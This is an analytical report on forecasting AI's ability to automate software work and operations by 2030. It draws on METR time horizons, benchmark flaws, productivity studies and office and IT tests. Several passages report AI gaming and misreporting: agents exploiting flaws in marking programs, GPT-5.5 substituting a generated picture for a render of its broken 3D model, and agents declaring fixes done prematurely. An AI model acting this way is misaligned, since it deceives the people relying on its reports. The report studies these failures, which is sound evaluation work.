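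A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original results, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its midpoint, the 50% horizon, toward longer tasks.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. METR found that four-fifths of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include several whose length METR has overestimated, which would make the top models' horizons too high. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

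These errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

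Even a small error in measuring the doubling time has a large effect on the forecast. If the 122-day figure is off by up to 10% either way, the forecast for 2030 could be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 500 work-years.

METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable, so the newest models have no precise measurement on this scale. Naam reproduces an indirect estimate by Benjamin Todd, who converted Anthropic's internal capability index into task length and got 30–40 hours, presumably at a 50% success rate. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February, that estimate would mean a doubling every 166–218 days by late November, which is near the long-run rate. If it was the 7 hours that METR found on private tasks, the doubling time would be 116–140 days. Even with nine more months of progress, the estimate therefore can't settle which trend line AI is on.

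Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the marking program instead of doing the work. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Counting these runs as passes rewards cheating, but failing them may be too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly. METR's estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it counted the cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

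### Tidy tasks and real work

The tasks on METR's list are easier to hand over to AI than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences that METR itself acknowledged in 2025. A program can mark every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgement. The agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else, few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

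Much programming comes with tests, so a model that can do the equivalent of 12 hours of debugging on a complex system has a useful skill. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth on tests in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use. But the horizons differed greatly between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A coding horizon is therefore a poor guide to when AI could run an office.

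The people METR times also know less about the task than a regular employee would. They are like new recruits or freelancers who have never seen the code. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the code well might finish up to ten times faster, so a 12-hour task on METR's scale could take the person who normally does it little more than an hour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers rare evidence from real work by estimating how often the company's agents completed tasks from its own researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

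Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This crude calculation, from two points in each month, suggests that the task length doubles about every five months, which is between the four-month and seven-month trends. The October figure is much lower than on METR's suite, and Todd's estimate of 30–40 hours is roughly 15 times as long. At an 80% success rate, the same curves show little growth in task length, which fits Naam's finding of slow progress at that level.

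Starting from OpenAI's real tasks also gives more believable numbers for 2030. From about 2.2 hours in mid-October 2026, task length would grow to roughly seven work-years by the end of 2030 at the fastest of the three doubling times, ten work-weeks at the middle one and one work-week at the slowest. The slowest result only just meets the weak reading on coding. The case for tasks of several days by 2030 is therefore strong but not certain, and it depends more on continued growth than METR's figures suggest.

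In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's evaluations. Models were still improving exponentially at tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. They lagged on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

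Designing a test is similar to deciding what software to build, since both require working out what would be worth having. A model could therefore keep doubling the length of the well-defined tasks it can complete and still need a person to define them. Such a model could satisfy the weak reading on coding, which starts from a written brief, but not the strong reading, in which AI maintains a product for a year without engineers.

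### Why the SWE-bench scores lost their value

Until early 2026, companies usually compared coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs that Epoch used in one of its forecasts. For each bug, the model gets the code from before the repair and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass.

OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. If those checks rejected every correct solution that differed from the original repair, a programmer who solved all 500 problems without having seen the original repairs would score about 84%.

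The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The original repairs are online, so they can end up in the training data too. This makes high scores hard to interpret, because a model that reproduces the original repair can pass a faulty check that would reject a better but different solution. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has longer problems and takes some of them from companies' private code, which makes the answers harder to memorise. But its public problems still come from open-source projects whose fixes anyone can read, and it still grades solutions with automatic checks. A longer problem usually has more correct solutions, so a check written around one of them is more likely to reject the others. Its public scores therefore have the same weaknesses as the older test's, and are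 no better a basis for a forecast to 2030.

METR's suite is less exposed to memorisation because about 85% of it is private, but it has problems with marking too. When METR revised its tasks for the new suite, it changed or removed some because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months, though they noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. They predicted that within five years AI would automate many tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real software work.

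The seven-month doubling trend implied a horizon of about 2.6 hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was twice the implied figure. Reaching a month-long horizon on METR's tasks by early 2030 now requires only about one doubling a year. It is still in doubt whether these results carry over to real software work.

Some people expected much faster progress and were disappointed at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's suite at the time. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025 and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months after GPT-5.

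*AI 2027* was also somewhat early. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best models scored about 75%. Another noted that its fastest curve reached four-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025, and did not see how any model that year could handle tasks eight times as long as GPT-5 could. No model did so that year, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve was early by only a few months.

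On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. If Todd's estimate of 30–40 hours is right, her median was too low, but her range included his estimate, and the January forecast was better than she thought in March.

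In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that models would solve nearly all of RE-Bench in 2027. By METR's scoring, that came true early. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 passed three of METR's five RE-Bench tasks every time, although its predecessor had failed each of them at least half the time. Opus 4.6 passed a fourth in 86% of attempts, and its predecessor had already mastered the fifth. Epoch also forecast that models would solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified in 2026, but this is no longer worth checking, because a perfect score would be as much evidence of memorisation as of skill.

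Forecasts of test results have mostly been wrong by months, and the cautious ones have more often predicted progress that was too slow. Forecasts of real work have done much worse. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of the research tasks AI can now do inside companies by more than a hundred times. *AI 2027* had warned that real work might lag well behind the benchmark. If the length of these tasks doubled every four months, it would take a little over two years to grow a hundredfold, and AI would reach the level the scenario predicted for now around the start of 2029. If it doubled once a year, AI would reach that level in 2033.

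## Whether coding ability becomes finished, usable software

An AI that does well on coding tests does little for a company until its code becomes part of a product that people use. Someone has to decide what to build, check the new code, test it with the rest of the product, release it and later repair it. Researchers have measured several of these steps in real projects, and they mostly find that AI greatly increases the amount of code and modestly increases the number of releases, but has had little visible effect so far on how much new software people use.

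### What METR's trials found

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from early 2025. METR asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks from well-known open-source projects they regularly worked on, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that most of the developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

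The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been slight. The tasks took two hours on average, twice the one-hour time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the developers knew the code unusually well. Newer models have made the 19% figure obsolete, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

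METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time taken by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. These results correspond to the speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times that the AI Futures Project considered. METR thinks these estimates are too low.

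METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks in case METR required them to do those tasks without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers struggled to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

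Surveys avoid some of these problems but bring back the problem of self-assessment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April about their gains from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Both answers can be accurate if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand and wasn't worth days of work.

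METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

### A company that set out to double its output

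*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to follow 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds those changes to the product's main code.

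The company reached the target in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, increased 2.31 times.

AI probably didn't cause all of this. He and colleagues estimated its share by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Most of it came gradually as developers used AI more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14–18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with time, but acknowledge that they are surer of its direction than its size.

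Developers can cheat on a target like this one by splitting one change into three. Most appear not to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features roughly doubled and bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret, because He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

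The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, which used mature projects. The difference matters for the forecast because banks, telephone networks and benefits offices mostly run on old software.

This company is a favourable case. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. But these results are counts of pull requests, which are several steps away from a product.

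### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the later steps with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who may be using AI privately, but it can't fully rule out that people adopt AI just as they start a busy project.

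The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds one project's code, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
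| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more versions. The gap is partly because AI-written code can be wordy, and each release may also contain more than it used to. But the pattern is the same for older tools, as autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the results in four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

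Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The app store figures also leave out software that companies sell to other companies or write for themselves, such as a tool that automates invoicing. AI may be more useful for that kind of software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cover some of that missing work. They use code, task list and calendar data from 718 firms on the same engineering analytics platform. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains only partly carried through to software output or employment. With agents, the main obstacle was code review, which took longer and more often led to requests for changes. The firms chose when to adopt AI, so this isn't a true experiment, but the agreement with Demirer and colleagues is useful because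 the samples are so different.

### What happens if writing code becomes free

The gains shrink because coding is only part of the work of producing software. Dubach (2026), a writer on technology, puts it at 25–35%. If a release takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code, and AI writes that code instantly, the other 70 hours remain. The same staff could then produce at most 43% more releases.

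The table divides the other 70 hours in a plausible way to show what else could happen. The division is invented for the example.

| Hours of human work | Before AI | Free coding | Free coding, but twice as much review | Free coding and testing, half as much review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Writing code | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
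| Release and support | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 90 | 45 |

If AI-written code needs twice as much review, two-thirds of the saving disappears. If AI also does the testing and half the review, the release takes less than half the original time. Most of the remaining gains therefore depend on work that coding benchmarks don't measure.

Demirer and colleagues express the same idea with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists also use for AI research, assumes an elasticity of 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is only 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of that stage is

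*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *X* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of *X* raises it by only 26%, because people still have to process what arrives. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, doubling *X* would raise output by 41%, and there would be no ceiling.

The elasticity describes how people worked with the tools of 2022–2026. It could rise quickly if AI learned to do more of the later stages, so it is a poor basis for predicting 2030. It still implies that a longer time horizon for coding won't produce a matching increase in finished software unless planning and review also change.

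### How much of the code AI writes

Companies usually report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30%. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

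Outside estimates are lower and cover a much broader group. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made about 4% of GitHub commits. The figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things at different dates.

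A high share also doesn't mean that AI is working autonomously. An autocomplete tool could write 80% of a program's characters while a person made every decision. The share can rise without people writing any less code. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 400, AI has written 80% of the code.

Three months after the 80% figure, Claude "led" only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company. That share covers more than coding, but it is closer to what the forecast is about. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, but the company still employed hundreds of engineers.

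### The port of Bun to Rust

The strongest example of AI completing a large software project is the port of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026, its developers used AI to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a complete program with real users, unlike the short, separate tasks in most benchmarks.

The job was unusually suitable for AI because people had mostly settled what to build and how to recognise success years earlier. The old program showed what the new one should do, down to details that nobody would think to put in a written brief. Bun also had a large set of automatic tests, so an agent could check that each piece of the new version worked, without waiting for a person.

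Many companies have similar work waiting, such as moving old business systems to modern languages. But these systems often have fewer tests, and nobody may remember why they behave as they do. The small gains in older code at the company He and colleagues studied suggest that an agent needs a reliable way to check its work as well as an existing program to work from.

Anthropic has an interest in the project looking successful, because it bought Bun in December 2025. Code that passes the tests can also have faults they don't cover. The port is still good evidence for the weak reading on coding, since rewriting such a program by hand would take far longer than several days. The strong reading would also require AI to build new features, which have no older version to copy.

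### Who checks the code

The extra code first causes trouble in review. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

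AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after a person first reviewed them. The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. That is a step towards autonomous coding, but people took it partly because they were overwhelmed, before anyone had established that AI reviewers were good enough.

Other projects show a similar but less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source projects from AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%.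 It was already only about 50% in early 2024, so AI doesn't fully explain why it is so low.

In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey in which 85% of 1,528 professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to checking it. GitLab sells tools for checking code, so its figure deserves less weight.

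### Whether the code lasts

Less review hasn't yet led to an obvious fall in quality. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These short-term measures don't capture security flaws, service failures or code that works today but will be difficult to change in three years.

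*The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* (Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which found that teams using AI delivered more software but that their delivery was less stable. The paper adds that AI tends to copy similar code into many places, often without the developer noticing, while developers spend less time tidying up. Developers then have to make any later fix in every copy.

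In a separate study of open-source projects, He and other colleagues (2026) found that Cursor sped up development in the short term but made code more complex in the long term. But a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) found no sign that code written with AI was harder for other developers to change later. The two results are compatible if AI-written code is manageable in small amounts and becomes a problem when a project grows faster than anyone can understand it. Some members of Gröpler's group saw the amount of code at their company double or triple within a year.

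Security is harder to judge. Gröpler and colleagues warn that AI can use outdated software components with known weaknesses, and that most security benchmarks inspect code without running it, which is less accurate. None of the large productivity studies measures security directly, so the stable quality figures are weak evidence about it. A flaw can remain in a product for years before an attacker finds it, and code that AI wrote in 2026 will still be in use in 2030.

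### What software engineers predict for 2030

Software engineers have published their own forecasts, and some already look cautious. Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues (2025) made ten predictions in *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products*, after a workshop in Norway and a literature review. They acknowledge that Claude helped them brainstorm the list, and the exact percentages don't deserve too much weight.

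Their first prediction is that by 2030 AI will generate 70% of routine code without any human keystrokes, and developers will spend less than a fifth of their time writing code from scratch. The leading companies are probably close to this already. The wider industry is harder to assess, because published figures for AI-generated code include code that people prompted, corrected or partly wrote.

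Amalfitano and colleagues also expect a crisis of poor-quality AI-written code, after which 60% of maintenance work will go into understanding and improving that code. The percentage could easily come true without a crisis, because if AI writes most new code, most maintenance will eventually involve AI-written code. Rising repair costs or more frequent failures would be better signs of a crisis, and so far only the DORA report gives evidence of this kind.

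In the 2026 conference talk *A Few Predicted Talks From QConAI 2030*, Arik predicts rising bills for AI use, many more apps by people who aren't developers, and a shift in engineers' work towards leading products and coordinating agents. Bills are already rising at He and colleagues' company, where spending on Claude Code went from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The April rate is about $10,000 a year per developer, still far less than an engineer's salary. The growth in new apps and the 86% rise in managers' output when they adopted AI fit her second prediction, though few of the new apps have found users.

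Gröpler and colleagues predicted in November 2025 that AI would generate most code and related documents within five years. They also expected it to deliver some features and bug fixes in familiar areas without a human-managed process, something they called "currently unthinkable". By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

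## Whether AI can be left to run operations

A coding task ends when someone accepts the result, but a process such as a help desk has new requests to handle every day. An AI system that runs such a process also acts directly on the real world. A test or a reviewer may catch faulty code before release, but a payment to the wrong supplier takes effect as soon as the system makes it. Mistakes can also build on each other, because the system relies on its own earlier records. An agent that files an invoice under the wrong customer in March may send that customer a reminder in April and a debt collector in June.

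### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the job. The agent then completes the job with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success rate per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | almost zero |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails a 50-step job about two times in five. To be equally reliable on a job ten times as long, it has to make a tenth as many errors per step.

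People also fall short of 99.99% accuracy, and they get through long jobs largely by noticing and correcting their mistakes. An agent that corrected nine out of ten of its own errors would move from the first row of the table to the second without becoming more accurate at each step.

Many operations are also easier than the table suggests, because they consist of separate cases. If an agent gives one customer the wrong answer, the next customer can still get the right one. A help desk that handles 2,000 cases a day at 99% accuracy makes 20 mistakes, and a check that catches nine-tenths of them leaves two. Whether two mistakes a day are acceptable depends on how serious they are. Giving someone the wrong opening time is a nuisance, but a benefits office that wrongly stops someone's payments may leave them unable to pay the rent.

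### How long a task AI can complete reliably

Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting in the time a person would need. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

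Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*, which is *T* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

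The measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are wider than Ord's formula predicts. In METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. On the same older set of tasks, METR later gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about an eleventh as long. The formula predicts 93 minutes. METR's old curve-fitting method, which it corrected in March 2026, probably exaggerated the gap somewhat.

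Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. This helps on very long tasks but makes short ones riskier, because more of the failures come early. Hamilton used a formula called the Weibull distribution,

*S* = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

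where *s* sets the overall length of task the agent can manage. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. For people, the figure is about 0.37.

The table applies three formulas to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns show when its successors would complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, assuming horizons keep doubling at a steady pace from February 2026 and the shape of the curve stays the same.

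| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% at 12 hours, doubling every 4 months | 99% at 12 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | early 2028 | summer 2029 |
| METR's logistic curve, *β* = 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

METR's data can't show which formula is right. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves in Hamilton's fits match the results about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR has too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence, and does not try to. At 99%, a handful of tasks with faulty marking could decide the result.

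Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, questions whether the failure rate falls at all as a task goes on. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 98% chance on another, and METR tests equal numbers of both, then 26% of attempts fail in the first hour, 18% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 12% of those still left fail in the third. The overall rate falls because attempts at the harder tasks drop out first, even though the rate for each kind of task stays constant.

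Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's older tasks, the results for five leading models were inconsistent with a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. This finding depends on assumptions that the data can't test, and for METR's newer tasks the result changes with how METR obtained the human completion times. If the failure rate does rise during a task, an agent needs more monitoring the longer it works without a fresh start.

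Agents usually either succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas Ord's constant rate would shorten it by a factor of four. A company that wants to automate a routine can therefore find out which kinds of case to hand over by testing the agent several times on each.

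### Tests in office and IT work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is closer to office work than METR's software tasks. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back an expense by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, matching it to emails and bank records, and entering it in an outdated web portal. While it works, a new email changes what it should do, and it has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records.

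The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the projects took a professional a median of about 11.5 hours and were worth a median of $200. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

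*ITBench* tests AI agents on keeping a company's computer systems running, compliant with security rules and within budget. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published a new version of the reliability tasks with IBM. In these tasks, the agent has to read a system's records and trace a fault to the component that caused it.

| Test | Earlier best result | Newest result |
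|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 21.2% (Qwen-CUA-Max, August 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, projects at professional standard | 2.5% (at launch) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| ITBench, reliability tasks | 11.4% (2025, original version) | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026, new version) |

The newest OSWorld figure, in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), comes from the model's developer. All these results predate the models released since September, which probably do better.

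The OSWorld score is low beside the coding results. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 88% of tasks that take 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8, a later model than the one METR measured at 12 hours, completed about a fifth. The test is deliberately awkward and strictly marked, but agents can operate the programs. On the older version of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%. Over a longer job, agents forget instructions, overlook messages that arrive while they are working and submit the result without checking it.

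Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often did much of a task and still failed. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors, even though that ability did the most to improve the 50-step job's chance of success. They also tended to guess when they should have asked the user. That is a serious weakness for autonomous operations, because people can't step in to handle an exception if the system doesn't recognise it.

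IBM and UC Berkeley found much the same in IT work. In 310 attempts by three models at ITBench's reliability tasks, the strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, with agents declaring the problem solved too early. A wrong inference near the start also led to further errors. The best score of 47%, from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, is for diagnosis alone. An agent that then had to repair the fault could make things worse by restarting or changing a component that was working.

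The Remote Labor Index shows the fastest improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance jobs AI can complete rose sixfold in less than a year, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the share slightly higher, at 16.1%. Success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, so a time horizon is a poor measure of AI's ability to do this kind of work. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some hours-long jobs in minutes. Much of the index is design and media work, so it is a weak guide to how well AI can handle invoicing or customer service.

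A company that relies on AI to check AI may believe its error rate is much lower than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and adjusted it until its verdicts matched theirs overall for earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and, instead of a render of it, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator had to open the model to notice. Still, the center's agents produced better work when a second AI reviewed it and sent it back for changes.

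Even high scores on such tests would not be enough to show that AI can run operations on its own. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the Remote Labor Index, GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks) and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Somebody has already decided what the job is and collected the files. In a real back office, working out which job an email refers to can take longer than doing the job.

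### Services that already run without constant supervision

Self-driving taxis are the clearest example of AI running a continuing service. The cars drive with no one at the wheel, and remote staff advise them when they meet a situation they can't resolve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an independent annual survey of the field, says autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. It calls them an exception among robots, which still struggle in unstructured surroundings.

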